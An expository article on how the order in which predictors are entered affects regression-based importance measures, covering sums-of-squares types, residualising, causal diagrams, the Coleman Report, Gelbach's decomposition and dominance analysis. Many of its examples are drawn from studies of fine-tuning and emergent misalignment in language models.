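Some researchers avoid choosing an order by giving each predictor its own regression. Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, tested whether language models could form the plurals of invented nouns in English, Spanish, Greek and Catalan. They compared how well a language's grammatical complexity and its number of speakers, a proxy for the amount of training data, explained differences in accuracy.

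Each predictor was significant by itself. The researchers compared them using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. Number of speakers scored 277.9 and complexity scored 290.7, where lower is better. Each predictor was entered first, so the order of entry cannot have distorted the comparison, which supports the words "better predicts" in the title.

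However, they don't separate the two explanations. The speaker numbers and complexity scores in the paper correlate at −.93 across the four languages, with the more complex languages having fewer speakers. Either predictor may therefore fit well in its own regression mainly because it is correlated with the other.

Pantelidou and colleagues did later enter both predictors together, and found that the best regression also included an interaction, meaning that the effect of each predictor depends on the level of the other. But that regression has four coefficients (an intercept, one for each predictor and one for the interaction), which is enough to reproduce any pattern of accuracy across four languages. It also predicts that, of two languages with similar numbers of speakers, the more complex one will have the higher accuracy. This prediction seems to rest on Greek and Catalan, which have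 about 12 million and 8 million speakers. Greek is more complex, and the models did better on it. More languages, especially large complex ones and small simple ones, are needed to support the researchers' broader conclusion that performance depends primarily on training data.

Fine-tuning a model on a new task often makes it worse at old ones, which researchers call forgetting. *RL's Razor* (2025) compares supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, with reinforcement learning, in which it earns rewards for its own answers. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting for the same performance on the new task. The proposed explanation is KL divergence, a measure of how far the fine-tuned model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), KL divergence on the new task predicts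 forgetting with an R² of .96.

This is a first-in R², so it doesn't show how much of the same variation another measure of change could explain. *RL's Razor* does compare KL divergence with one rival predictor, the training method. On a toy image task, runs from reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning fell on a single curve of forgetting against KL divergence, so the method adds little or nothing once KL divergence is known. If the method were entered first, it would be credited with some of the variation, because reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. Two further experiments support putting KL divergence first. Supervised fine-tuning on data designed to minimise KL divergence could outperform reinforcement learning, and supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a reinforcement-learned model matched that model's balance of new learning and forgetting.

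*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a much weaker relationship. The correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was .52 across all its models, training methods and datasets, which is an R² of about .27. Pooling different models and datasets probably explains some of the difference, since each may have its own curve. The disagreement is about the strength of a single predictor, so it isn't an order effect.

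Zhang and colleagues likewise examined training loss and earlier activations in separate experiments on emergent misalignment. Their R² of 20–50% comes from many predictors entered together, the squared projections of each test question's activations onto 150 random directions. They use it to show that the earlier activations carry information about later misalignment, and don't compare it with the share that training loss explains. None of these fine-tuning studies ranks predictors by how much R² each adds when entered in turn, so there is no order to reverse. These studies also don't show whether the activations would still predict misalignment with training loss in the regression.

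### Orders set by software

An analyst can use an order of entry without choosing one. Analysis of variance (ANOVA) has three main ways of dividing the variation in an outcome into a sum of squares for each predictor.

Type I sums of squares are sequential. The software enters the terms in the order the analyst typed them and assigns each term the increase in explained variation at its step. Dividing that increase by the total sum of squares gives the term's ΔR². Type II sums of squares adjust each term for all the others except interactions that contain it. Type III sums of squares adjust each term for all the others, including those interactions. In a regression without interactions, Types II and III both give each predictor's last-in R².

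Here is how the invented example would come out, as shares of the total variation:

| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type I, typed as A, B, C | .360 | .033 | .050 | .443 |
| Type I, typed as C, B, A | .120 | .163 | .160 | .443 |
| Type II or III, typed in any order | .120 | .002 | .050 | .17 |

In R, the standard `anova()` function prints Type I results for a single regression, and `anova_lm()` in the Python library statsmodels does the same by default. An analyst who uses either one and lists predictors alphabetically may have run a hierarchical regression in alphabetical order without meaning to. The `Anova()` function in R's car package defaults to Type II, and SPSS defaults to Type III. The same formula could therefore give different shares for the same predictor in different programs.

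A paper that says only "we ran an ANOVA" therefore leaves its order unclear. One quick test is to add up the shares. If the predictors are correlated and their shares add up exactly to R², the sums of squares are probably Type I. (Giving `anova()` two or more regressions is a different matter. It then tests whether the larger one fits better, as Pantelidou and colleagues did, and the analyst has to say which regressions to compare.)

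If a regression contains A, B and their product (the interaction), the coefficient of A describes its effect when B is zero. Subtracting the mean from B makes this the effect when B is at its average, which changes A's Type III sum of squares but not the regression's predictions. The Type II test of A avoids this by leaving the product out.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, state which type of sums of squares they used, and their design makes the choice irrelevant. They studied chain-of-thought, the reasoning that some language models write out before answering. To separate the effect of the written reasoning from the effect of the model reading it, they gave each of seven models the reasoning of all seven, including its own. This produced 49 combinations with one result each. They used ambiguous questions that 100 people had answered,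 so they could measure both accuracy and how closely each model's probabilities matched the spread of human answers.

On one of three datasets, the source of the reasoning explained 99.5% of the variation in accuracy, and the model reading it explained 0.1%. For the distance between the model's probabilities and the human answers, the source of the reasoning explained 8.7% of the variation and the model explained 83.3%. The two factors are uncorrelated because every model read every piece of reasoning. Type I sums of squares would therefore have given the same figures in either order, so the order of entry can't explain the contrast between the two outcomes.

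The shares still need to be read alongside the total amount of variation. When the seven models followed their own reasoning on that dataset, their accuracy ranged only from 61% to 69%, and the 99.5% is a share of differences about that size. Chen, Hu and colleagues also left the interaction between model and reasoning out of the regression, so any effect of that interaction is part of the small remainder.

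### Orders set by selection

Forward selection uses the data to choose the order in which predictors enter, and a paper may report only the predictors it kept. In the invented example, the program entered A, then C, and left B out. But A's correlation with the outcome is only slightly higher than B's (.60 versus .55). In samples of 100 fine-tuned models, B would have the higher correlation about one time in five.

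If B went first, the program would add A next and C last. With a few hundred models, all three steps would normally be significant, and the published regression would contain all three. Its R² would be .443 instead of .442. So two labs could get nearly identical fits but disagree about whether the training data belong in the explanation.

Full stepwise selection also removes predictors that are no longer significant. It would usually drop B after C had entered, which makes the final set more stable but doesn't establish which predictors are important. When a paper uses any such procedure, readers can check whether it reports each rejected predictor's correlation with the outcome. Without that correlation, they can't tell whether a rejected predictor was redundant or irrelevant.

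### Residualising

The order of predictors is hardest to spot when an analyst sets it before the main regression, by residualising one predictor on another. To residualise B on A, the analyst predicts B from A and keeps only the errors. In the invented example these errors are B − .70A, and by construction they don't correlate with A. The analyst then enters A and the residualised B into a regression for the outcome.

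With B residualised on A, A explains .360 and B explains .033, whichever is entered first. This doesn't prove that A matters more, because by residualising B the analyst chose the increments that come from entering A first and B second. Residualising A on B instead would give B .303 and A .091, again in either order.

Residualising B on A changes A's coefficient rather than B's, contrary to what people expect. When the regression contains A and the original B, their coefficients are .42 and .25. After the analyst residualises B, A's coefficient rises to .60, its plain correlation with the outcome, because A no longer shares any credit with B. B's coefficient (per unit of the original scale) is still .25, because it was already adjusted for A.

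Papers may describe this step by saying that the researchers "orthogonalised" a predictor, "regressed out" model size or "removed the effect of" text length. Whatever they removed was entered first. That may be sensible, but the reason has to come from outside the regression, just as it would if they had entered the predictors in numbered steps.

Some researchers residualise only the outcome. They predict Y from A, keep the errors, and test how well the original B predicts them. This gives B less credit than entering it last. In the invented example, B explains only .017 of the total variation in Y, about half its ΔR² of .033 after A. This happens because B still contains the part it shares with A, which can't help predict the errors left after A. The result is B's ΔR² multiplied by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between A and B, so a stronger correlation reduces B's credit more.

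## When a fixed order is justified

Readers often take one table of increments as the answer to three different questions:

- Does A add anything beyond B?
- Does A matter more than B?
- How much of the variation in the outcome does A cause?

The first question determines the order of entry. Suppose a lab can easily score its training data before fine-tuning and is deciding whether to also record activations afterwards. The lab needs A's ΔR² after B, which is .091. A's R² on its own is irrelevant to that decision.

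The second question doesn't specify an order, and no single order can answer it, because the two increments have different starting points. Its meaning also depends on how the answer will be used. In *The Importance of Variable Importance*, the Census Bureau statistician Charles Coleman (2022), who is not the Coleman of the 1966 report, separates explanation from prediction. If B affected the outcome only by changing A, knowing B would not help someone who already knew A to predict the outcome, but B would still be part of the explanation.

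A fixed order can help with the third question if the analyst has a defensible account of what causes what. The analyst can write that account down as a causal diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its effect.

### Three causal diagrams

The three diagrams below leave out C for now and are all based on the same correlations: .60 between A and the outcome Y, .55 between B and Y, and .70 between A and B.

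In the first diagram, the training data (B) shape the activations (A), which shape behaviour (Y), and the data also affect behaviour directly. If nothing else affects any two of these variables, B's total effect on Y equals its correlation with Y, .55. The regression on both predictors splits this effect into a direct part, which is B's coefficient of .25, and a part that runs through A. Raising B by one standard deviation raises A by .70 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of A raises Y by .42, so the part through A is about .30.

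When B is entered first, both increments have a causal meaning. B's .303 is the variance due to its effect by both routes, and A's .091 is the variance due to influences on the activations other than the data.

Entering A first leaves B with only .033. A is a mediator here, a variable through which another variable has its effect. Controlling for A means comparing models with the same internal shift, which leaves out any harm the data did by causing that shift. If the data worked entirely through the activations, B's correlation with Y would be .70 × .60, or .42. B would then explain 18% of the variation when entered first and 0% when entered after A. A lab that concluded from the 0% that its training data didn't matter would be wrong, because cleaning up the data would still change the model's behaviour.

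Entering a mediator first can also distort the estimate of the remaining direct effect. Suppose the base model's earlier safety training reduces both the internal shift and the harmful answers. Among models with the same shift, those trained on more harmful data will tend to have had more safety training, which offset the data's effect on the shift. B's coefficient after A is entered then mixes the data's direct effect with the effect of safety training.

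In the second diagram, neither predictor affects the other, but a common cause drives both. That cause might be how wrong the training answers are, which affected both kinds of measurement in the experiments by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues. If A and B each affect Y, and the common cause has no other route to Y, their effects are again .42 and .25. But the .30 that was B's indirect effect in the first diagram is now a spurious part of B's correlation with Y, which arises because B correlates with A. Whichever predictor enters first is credited with some of the other's effect. Each predictor's increment has a causal meaning only when that predictor enters last, so no single order works for both.

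The common cause may also affect behaviour directly. In the extreme case, a hidden cause that correlates at .87 with A, .80 with B and .69 with Y would produce all three of the example's correlations even if neither A nor B had any effect on Y. If an analyst could measure this cause and enter it first, it would explain 47% of the variation, and A and B would add nothing. Without that measurement, the analyst would get the example's increments in both orders, and none of them would have a causal meaning.

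In the third diagram, A is only a by-product, like the thermometer reading. The data affect both the activations and the behaviour, but the activations don't affect the behaviour. Entering B first credits the real cause with .303, while entering A first wrongly credits A with .360.

The example doesn't fit the simplest version of this diagram, in which B is the only link between A and Y. In that version, A and Y would correlate at .70 × .55, or .385, and A would add nothing after B. Their actual correlation is .60. A could still be a by-product of something harmful in the data that B doesn't measure, or of the behaviour itself, if the lab records activations while the model is writing harmful answers. So A's increment of .091 after B doesn't establish that A causes anything.

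### Graph-based variance decomposition

Saarela and Karvanen (2026), in *Graph-based causal variance decompositions*, develop this reasoning into a general method. They divide the variance of the outcome in a chosen order and give each predictor the component

$$\Delta_j = E[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid \text{earlier predictors})] - E[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid \text{earlier predictors and } X_j)].$$

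The first term is the average variance in the outcome among cases that are alike on the earlier predictors. The second is the average variance among cases that are also alike on X_j. If all the relations are linear, dividing Δ_j by the total variance gives the usual ΔR². The definition also covers curved relations, interactions and categorical predictors, such as which lab trained a model.

A topological order places every variable after its causes. In the first diagram above, the order is B, A, Y. The component for X_j in such an order has a causal meaning if the earlier predictors remove all confounding between X_j and the outcome by blocking every path that links the two through a common cause. If the diagram has no hidden common causes, every component in a topological order meets this condition.

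A hidden cause may remove the causal meaning of one component without affecting the rest, so the analyst checks them one at a time. Saarela and Karvanen give a hospital example. A patient's social group affects their clinical condition, both affect which hospital they attend, and all three affect whether they receive timely treatment. If something unmeasured affects both condition and treatment, the component for condition loses its causal meaning, but the components for social group, which enters first, and hospital, which enters last, keep theirs.

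Some correlated variables have no causal order. If the lab trains for longer on more harmful datasets, for example, neither B (the data) nor C (the amount of training) causes the other. Entering B first would credit the data with some of the effect of longer training. Saarela and Karvanen would put B and C in a single cluster. Together they explain .323, and A then adds .120. If the lab's habit affects behaviour only through B and C, and nothing else confounds the diagram, both figures have a causal meaning, but the data no longer have a separate figure. Other researchers average over all the topological orders, which gives a restricted form of the Shapley share, but Saarela and Karvanen treat the order as part of the question.

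They also allow orders that deliberately break the causal sequence. A researcher might enter clinical condition before social group, even though social group partly causes condition, to find out whether equally ill patients from different groups receive different treatment. The component for social group then measures the effect of social group on treatment with condition held fixed. With this order, a hidden cause of both condition and treatment would bias the component for social group too.

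Saarela and Karvanen simulated a population in which disadvantaged patients were more severely ill on average, which raised their chance of timely treatment, while other effects of disadvantage lowered it. They chose the numbers so that these effects cancelled out. Social group accounted for almost none of the variance in the topological order, but 7–8% when clinical condition entered first. Both results are correct, because group membership made little difference overall but equally ill patients still received unequal treatment.

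The simulations also tested how well researchers could estimate the components from samples of 500 or 1,500 patients. Estimates had little bias when the regression had the right form. When the hospital's effect differed between social groups and the regression left this out, the estimated hospital component was too small. XGBoost, a machine-learning method that the researchers tuned for accurate prediction, underestimated some components, and larger samples only partly corrected this. The 95% intervals contained the true value too rarely for some components, especially those near zero. With the wrong regression, a larger sample could make the intervals miss the true value more often, because they narrowed around a biased estimate.

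Every simulation used the correct causal diagram, so the results don't show how misleading a wrong diagram would be. A wrong diagram may be the bigger danger for AI models, since researchers are often unsure whether an internal feature is a cause or a by-product.

### The Coleman Report

*Equality of Educational Opportunity* (Coleman, Campbell and colleagues, 1966) had a plausible reason to enter family background before school resources. Parents' education comes before a child's schooling and isn't caused by it. If background affects which school a child attends, and both affect achievement, then the topological order, with causes before effects, puts background first. Background's share of the explained variance then includes any advantage that families gain by getting their children into better schools, and the schools' share is what they contribute apart from background.

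The report's conclusion was only about the influence of schools *independent* of background, which is the first of the three questions. Many readers took it to mean that schools don't matter, which doesn't follow. Even the causal reading of the first step is doubtful if another factor, such as regional wealth, raises both parents' education and the quality of schools.

Hanushek recalls in Education Next's *What Matters for Student Achievement* (2016) that the statistics were so difficult that a Harvard seminar of some 80 researchers met weekly for a year without agreeing on how to interpret them. The debate over schools and families has lasted, and Gamoran and Long (2006) judge that it is probably the report's most cited contribution in *Equality of Educational Opportunity*, a retrospective with the same title as the original.

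In *The Determinants of Scholastic Achievement*, the economists Bowles and Levin (1968) objected that the report had measured school resources poorly, controlled inadequately for social background, and used statistical techniques unsuitable for predictors that depend on each other. They concluded that the evidence failed to support many of the report's findings. Poor measurement would tend to hide the effect of resources, but inadequate control for background would tend to exaggerate it.

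According to Cain and Watts, Coleman's reply to them suggested that printing the regression coefficients would encourage reckless interpretations. They answered that publishing shares of variance is hardly more responsible just because the shares always lie between 0 and 1. In *The Evaluation of Equality of Educational Opportunity*, an August 1968 RAND Corporation paper replying to a critique, Coleman maintained that the analysis of resources gave a strong basis for the report's inference about school factors.

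Cain and Watts thought that neither side in the dispute over order had a theory that made the order worth arguing about. Their made-up population shows why the order was a distraction for anyone choosing a policy. School quality explained only about 9% of the variation in achievement when entered last, yet moving schools between neighbourhoods until the correlation between school quality and home background went from .50 to −.50 would halve the variance in achievement. They warn that a policy can look weak in survey data simply because nobody had pursued it vigorously.

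Hanushek similarly notes that the length of the school year varied little between the schools in the survey, so it could explain little of the variation in achievement, even if adding days would help pupils a great deal. Even when predictors are entered in the right causal order, their shares of variance describe only the range of conditions in the data, not what would happen outside it.

Later research supports part of the report. Hanushek says the great majority of results show no significant link between achievement and standard resources such as spending. The order of entry doesn't affect a test of a final coefficient, so this weak link is probably not just a result of that order. But researchers have found large differences in how much different teachers' pupils learn, mostly between classrooms in the same school. The report compared whole schools, so it missed most of those differences.

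*Boosting Educational Attainment and Adult Earnings* examined school spending increases that followed court-ordered finance reforms. These increases should be unrelated to the characteristics of families or schools. The study found that they helped low-income children go further in education and do better economically as adults, with only small effects for other children. This design is meant to remove the correlation between spending and family background, so there is less shared variance to argue over.

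### When coefficients change

Some researchers track a coefficient instead of R². They start with the predictor of interest, add controls one at a time, and credit each control with the change in that predictor's coefficient. *When Do Covariates Matter?* (Gelbach, 2016) shows that the credit each control gets also depends on the order of entry when the controls correlate with each other.

In the invented example, B's coefficient is .55 when B is the only predictor. Adding A reduces it to .25, and then adding C reduces it to .07. If C is added before A, the coefficient falls first to .47 and then to .07. The total drop is .48 in both orders, but the amount attributed to A is .30 when A is added first and .40 when it is added after C.

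Gelbach's alternative uses the formula for omitted-variable bias, which gives the change in a coefficient when a regression leaves out relevant predictors:

$$b_{\text{alone}} - b_{\text{full}} = \sum_k \gamma_k\,\beta_k.$$

Here γ_k is the coefficient of the original predictor in a regression that predicts control *k*, and β_k is the coefficient of control *k* in the full regression. For A, these are .70 and .50, which multiply to .35. For C, they are .50 and .27, which multiply to .13.

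| Method | Drop credited to A | Drop credited to C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A added first | .295 | .188 | .483 |
| C added first | .400 | .083 | .483 |
| Gelbach's decomposition | .350 | .133 | .483 |

The decomposition doesn't depend on the order of the controls because both coefficients for each control come from regressions that don't change with the sequence. py-econometrics' *How much do Covariates Matter?* applies it to the pay gap between men and women, which education, experience and industry might each partly explain.

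Gelbach's method removes the dependence on order, but its result still depends on which controls are in the full regression. The formula also does not distinguish a mediator from a confounder, a variable that affects both the predictor and the outcome. The analyst has to make that distinction, because the drop in the coefficient is bias that the control has removed if the control is a confounder, but a real effect that it has hidden if it is a mediator.

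### Entering confounds first

Researchers often need to rule out a dull explanation before they test an interesting one. They enter the dull predictor first, credit it with all the variance the two share, and see whether the interesting one explains any more. Cacioli's test of digit boundaries worked this way, and so do studies that enter the acoustic properties of speech before using a language model to predict brain activity. If the interesting predictor still improves the fit, the improvement can't come from its overlap with the dull one. Choosing the order in advance also prevents the analyst from trying both orders and reporting the better result.

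There is also a causal argument for entering confounders first. A true confounder comes before both the predictor and the outcome in a topological order. In the first diagram, B (the data) confounds the effect of A (the activations) because the data affect both the activations and the behaviour. Entering A first would credit the activations with .360, which includes variation that the data produced by another route.

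The usual objection to entering the confound first is that this credits it with all the shared variance. A's increment falls from .360 to .091 when B is entered first, and the regression doesn't establish that the difference should be attributed to B. That is acceptable in a strict test of whether A adds anything, but not when estimating how much A matters.

The objection is strongest when the supposed confound is partly a result of the predictor. Suppose researchers want to know whether harmful training data increase the rate of harmful answers, and they enter average answer length first because longer answers have more room for something harmful. If fine-tuning on the harmful data makes the model write longer answers, length is a mediator, and controlling for it removes part of the effect they want to measure. A poorly measured confound creates the opposite problem, because some of its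 influence remains after the first step and can be wrongly attributed to the next predictor.

Restricting the controls to variables that come before the predictor avoids mediators but not every problem. *Controls*, a chapter on causal inference, describes one of the remaining problems, called M-bias. Imagine that a dataset's popularity depends on who made it and on its subject. The maker also influences its length, and the subject influences how many harmful answers a model fine-tuned on the dataset gives. Length and harmful answers are unrelated, but popularity correlates with each at .50.

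Length explains none of the variation in harmful answers when it is entered first, but 8% when it is entered after popularity. Among equally popular datasets, those from well-known makers tend to have less popular subjects. Controlling for popularity therefore creates a link between length and subject, and through subject, between length and harmful answers.

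## Dominance analysis across all subsets of predictors

Entering predictors in a fixed order needs a justification from outside the regression, and often there isn't one. Dominance analysis doesn't need a fixed order because it compares two predictors by how much each adds to the same regression. The psychologist David Budescu introduced it in *Dominance Analysis* (1993), where one predictor dominates another if it is more useful in every subset regression. Ten years later, Razia Azen and Budescu added two weaker levels of dominance. In the invented example, the method ranks the activation shift (A) above both the data measure (B) and the amount of training (C), but it doesn't settle how B and C rank against each other.

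### Comparing predictors from the same starting point

The analyst first fits a regression on every subset of the predictors, which produces the all-subsets table. For each pair, the analyst then goes through every subset that contains neither predictor, including the empty one, and compares what each predictor would add to it. With three predictors, each pair needs two comparisons:

| Pair | Already in the regression | ΔR² of each | Larger |
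|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | nothing | A .360, B .303 | A |
| A and B | C | A .282, B .163 | A |
| A and C | nothing | A .360, C .160 | A |
| A and C | B | A .091, C .021 | A |
| B and C | nothing | B .303, C .160 | B |
| B and C | A | B .033, C .082 | C |

The increments in each row start from the same regression, unlike those in the two analysts' dispute. Comparing two of them therefore means comparing the R² of two regressions with the same number of predictors.

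A has the larger increment in all four of its comparisons, yet B has the largest increment in three of the six orders of entry, those where B enters before A. Dominance guarantees a larger increment when the two predictors are each added separately to the same regression, but not in every order of entry.

If A and B were the only predictors, the only comparison would be between their first-in R²s. Dominance analysis would then rank the internal shift above its rival in the analysts' dispute, 36% to 30%, simply because it has the higher correlation with the outcome, which the analysts already knew. The method becomes informative with three or more predictors, when one predictor can add more than another to some subsets but not to others.

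### Complete, conditional and general dominance

Let P be the set of all p predictors. X *completely dominates* Z if

$$R^2(S \cup \{X\}) > R^2(S \cup \{Z\}) \quad \text{for every } S \subseteq P \setminus \{X, Z\}.$$

With p predictors, one predictor completely dominates another only if it improves the model's fit more when added to each of the 2^(p−2) subsets of the remaining predictors. Luchman (2024), in *Relative importance analysis for count regression models*, calls this level of dominance non-compensatory because a large advantage in one subset can't make up for a small disadvantage in another.

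Conditional dominance allows some compensation. For each subset size k, the analyst averages X's increments over all the subsets of that size that don't contain X:

$$C_X^{(k)} = \text{average of } \Delta R^2(X \mid S) \text{ over all } S \subseteq P \setminus \{X\} \text{ with } |S| = k.$$

X *conditionally dominates* Z if X's average is higher than Z's at every subset size from 0 to p − 1. Each predictor's averages include subsets that contain the other. For instance, A's average at size one is the mean of its .091 after B and its .282 after C.

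General dominance compares one number per predictor, the average of those averages. *Bias Correction for Relative Importance Measures via Doubly Stochastic Reallocation* (2026) gives it as a single weighted sum, which in this notation is

$$C_X = \frac{1}{p} \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{X\}} \frac{1}{\binom{p-1}{|S|}}\, \Delta R^2(X \mid S).$$

X *generally dominates* Z if C_X is larger than C_Z. The example's figures are:

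| Predictors already in the regression | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | .360 | .303 | .160 |
| One | .186 | .098 | .051 |
| Two | .120 | .002 | .050 |
| Average of the three rows | .222 | .134 | .087 |

The bottom row adds up to the total R² of .443, and is numerically identical to the Shapley shares.

The weights are easy to overlook. *General anaesthesia decreases the uniqueness of brain functional connectivity*, a neuroscience study, defines total dominance as an average over all the submodels and adds that the values sum to the complete model's adjusted R². A plain average wouldn't produce that sum. In the example, it would give .213, .125 and .078, which total only .416, because the two subsets of size one would get too much weight.

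If X completely dominates Z, it also conditionally dominates Z. At a given subset size, some of the subsets in X's average don't contain Z, and X's increment is larger than Z's for these by definition. The rest have the form T ∪ {Z}, and each can be paired with T ∪ {X} in Z's average. Both increments end at the regression with T, X and Z, but X's is larger because it starts from R²(T ∪ {Z}), which is lower than R²(T ∪ {X}). In the example, A adds .091 after B, while B adds .033 after A. Every increment in X's average is therefore paired with a smaller one in Z's, so X's average is larger at every size.

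Conditional dominance implies general dominance because a predictor that is ahead at every size must be ahead on average. Neither implication works in reverse.

### Undecided pairs

B explains more than C when nothing else is in the regression, but C adds more than B once A is in. Neither completely dominates the other, so the pair is undecided. Nathans and colleagues list Budescu's four possible outcomes for a pair and distinguish this one from a tie, in which two predictors contribute equally. More data wouldn't settle which of B and C adds more, because the example's correlations have no sampling error and the answer depends on what else is in the regression.

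Conditional dominance also fails for B and C, because B's average increment is larger than C's in the first two rows but smaller in the last (.002 against .050). With three predictors, this reversal follows from the fact that C adds more than B to a model containing only A. B's last-in increment is .443 minus the R² of A and C, and C's is .443 minus the R² of A and B, so the predictor that adds more to A must also have the larger last-in increment.

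With four or more predictors, one predictor can dominate another conditionally but not completely. The documentation of *dominanceanalysis*, a package for the statistical language R, gives an example in which five tests predict a measure of general intelligence. Reading has a higher average increment than picture completion at every subset size. But picture completion adds more than reading in two of their eight direct comparisons. When only vocabulary is already in the regression, picture completion adds .125 and reading adds .077. The likely reason is that vocabulary overlaps heavily with reading. Vocabulary explains .265 alone but adds only .009 after reading.

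General dominance would rank B (.134) above C (.087), which would hide the disagreement. With three predictors, the gap between two general dominance values is the average of the gaps in their two direct comparisons. B leads C by .143 with nothing else in the regression and trails by .049 with A included, so its average lead is .047. A lab that already records activations and can add one more measurement should prefer C, but a report of only the general values would lead it to choose B.

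The package's documentation also analyses a survey of clerical workers with six predictors of an overall rating. General dominance ranks all 15 pairs of predictors, while complete dominance leaves four undecided. One of the four is raises and privileges, although raises have an average contribution of .120 and privileges .051. With complaints and learning already in the regression, privileges add .007 and raises add almost nothing. This small reversal is enough to leave the pair undecided because complete dominance ignores the size of the difference, so it is worth checking the increments before reading much into an undecided pair.

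Averages by subset size can reveal suppression, because a suppressor's contribution tends to grow as more predictors enter. Nathans and colleagues predict 301 pupils' reasoning scores from three tests of mathematical aptitude. The addition test contributes .002 alone, .009 on average with one other test present, and .022 with both. It barely correlates with reasoning, but it removes irrelevant variation from the other two tests.

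Averaging can also hide suppression. In the example, C's average contribution is nearly the same when one other predictor is already in the model (.051) as when two are (.050), even though C adds more after A and B together (.050) than after B alone (.021).

Some researchers convert general dominance values into percentages of R², which hides how much variation the whole regression explains. In *A Formative Study of Brief Affective Text* (2026), a study of student health, academic language accounts for 36.2% of the explained variation in one outcome. Its average contribution to R² is .0014, so the whole regression explains only about 0.4% of the variation in that outcome.

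### Cost and software

Dominance analysis of p predictors requires 2^p − 1 regressions, which is seven for three predictors, 1,023 for ten and over a million for twenty. Zhang and colleagues predicted misalignment with a regression on 150 random activation directions, and a dominance analysis of those directions would require about 10^45 regressions.

Analysts can run fewer regressions by entering related predictors as a group. *A Primer on Dominance Analysis* (2024) gives the example of 20 predictors, of which five measure health and six measure finances. Treating each of those two groups as a single predictor leaves 11 predictors and 2,047 regressions. The 150 directions could likewise enter as one group, "activations", to compare with training loss or model size. However, the analysis would no longer rank the predictors within a group.

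Complete dominance is also harder to achieve with more predictors. With ten, one predictor must contribute more than another in all 256 subsets of the remaining eight, and contributing slightly less in just one subset leaves the pair undecided.

The R package prints all three levels of dominance and the increments they are based on. It also accepts a correlation matrix in place of raw data, so a reader can run it on the six correlations in the invented example or on those in a published paper. Stata users can run the commands domin and domme, and Azen and Budescu published a macro for SAS. The anaesthesia study used the Python package dominance-analysis. Analysts can repeat the procedure on resampled data to see how stable the rankings are.

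### Other kinds of outcome

Nothing in the definitions requires R² itself. They need a number for how well each subset fits.

Acemoglu and colleagues credit Azen and Traxel (2009) with extending dominance analysis to yes/no outcomes. Azen and Traxel slightly preferred McFadden's index among the pseudo-R²s they considered. Some software uses the raw log-likelihood instead, which ranks predictors in the same way but can make small contributions look large. In a car insurance example from Acemoglu and colleagues, the type of car contributes 2.92 to the log-likelihood, more than any of the other 12 predictors, but this is about 1% of the uncertainty in the outcome.

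For counts, such as the number of harmful answers in a fixed set of conversations, Luchman recommends the deviance R², whose maximum is always 1. McFadden's index would rank the predictors in the same order. In the example of visits to the doctor, it multiplies every predictor's contribution by .71, so days of reduced activity account for .088 instead of .125.

Multilevel models are harder to handle because they have variation both within and between groups, and each kind has its own version of R². The analyst starts from a model with only the group baselines and measures what the predictors add. The R package's documentation applies several of these indices to an experiment that tested three fertilisers on peas in six blocks of land. Nitrogen completely dominates potassium, which completely dominates phosphate, when the index is the share of within-block variation explained, but the ranking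 reverses for between-block variation.

The reversal probably comes from how the between-block index is calculated. Each block received the fertilisers equally, so they can't explain why some blocks yielded more than others. But when nitrogen reduces the unexplained variation within blocks, the model attributes more of the remaining variation to differences between blocks, and nitrogen's score on the between-block index falls. Phosphate's average contribution on the within-block index is −.030, which is impossible with an ordinary R². Anyone applying dominance analysis to answers grouped by language model therefore has to state the index as well as the level of dominance.

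An analysis can also have several outcomes, such as rates of harmful, dishonest and sycophantic answers. One replacement for R² accounts for correlations between the outcomes by comparing the determinant of the errors' covariance matrix with that of the outcomes' covariance matrix. *Comparing Predictors in Multivariate Regression Models* (Azen and Budescu, 2006) shows that a predictor can dominate on each outcome separately without dominating on all of them together, and vice versa.

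The choice of index matters less within a single family of linear regressions. Azen (2000), in *Inference for Predictor Comparisons*, concludes that replacing R² with adjusted R² or AIC leaves the comparisons unchanged. This must be true for complete dominance, because the two regressions in each comparison have the same number of predictors and so receive the same penalty. It is less certain for the averages, because AIC uses the logarithm of the squared errors, which changes the relative size of the increments and could reverse the order of two predictors with close averages.

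### Use in studies of AI models

Dominance analysis is still used mainly in psychology and related fields. *Comparing Facets of Emotion Dysregulation as Daily Cannabis Use Predictors* uses it partly because conclusions from hierarchical regression can change with the order in which predictors are entered. That problem is just as common in research on AI models, but very few studies published in 2025 and 2026 seem to have applied dominance analysis to model behaviour.

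*Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) examines AI coding agents, which combine a language model with a framework, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. The study fits one regression with only the framework as a predictor and another with only the language model. It then divides the framework's R² by the language model's and calls the ratio a dominance indicator. With just two predictors, the one with the higher R² on its own also dominates in Budescu's sense, so the ratio correctly identifies which predictor dominates.

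A ratio near 1 doesn't establish shared explanatory power, contrary to the study's interpretation, because two unrelated predictors that each explain 30% of the variance would also have a ratio of 1. There are also so many frameworks that randomly shuffling their labels still produced an average R² of .33. Framework can therefore look like the dominant predictor partly because it has many categories.

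Chen and colleagues came closer to a dominance analysis in their work on forecasting misbehaviour from training data. They compared their four predictors by standardised coefficients and by how much worse the regression fitted when they dropped each one. Dropping a predictor measures what it adds when entered last, after the other three. All four of these contributions were significant but differed sharply in size. A dominance analysis would also average what each predictor adds to smaller subsets of each size. Fitting all fifteen possible regressions on the four predictors would show whether the same ones add the most there too.

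### Criticisms and replies

One complaint about dominance analysis is that the extra work may not change the answer. Nathans and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Baltes and others, who found that it added nothing to traditional measures in their data except when some predictors contributed little. *A Monte Carlo comparison of relative importance methodologies* tested the method against four older indices, including squared correlations and squared coefficients, on simulated data with varying overlap between predictors, and concluded that dominance analysis was both a conceptual and an empirical improvement. Simulations can show when the indices disagree, but there is no true "importance" to score them against. The better argument for dominance analysis is that its definition is explicit and that it can return "undecided", which no single index can.

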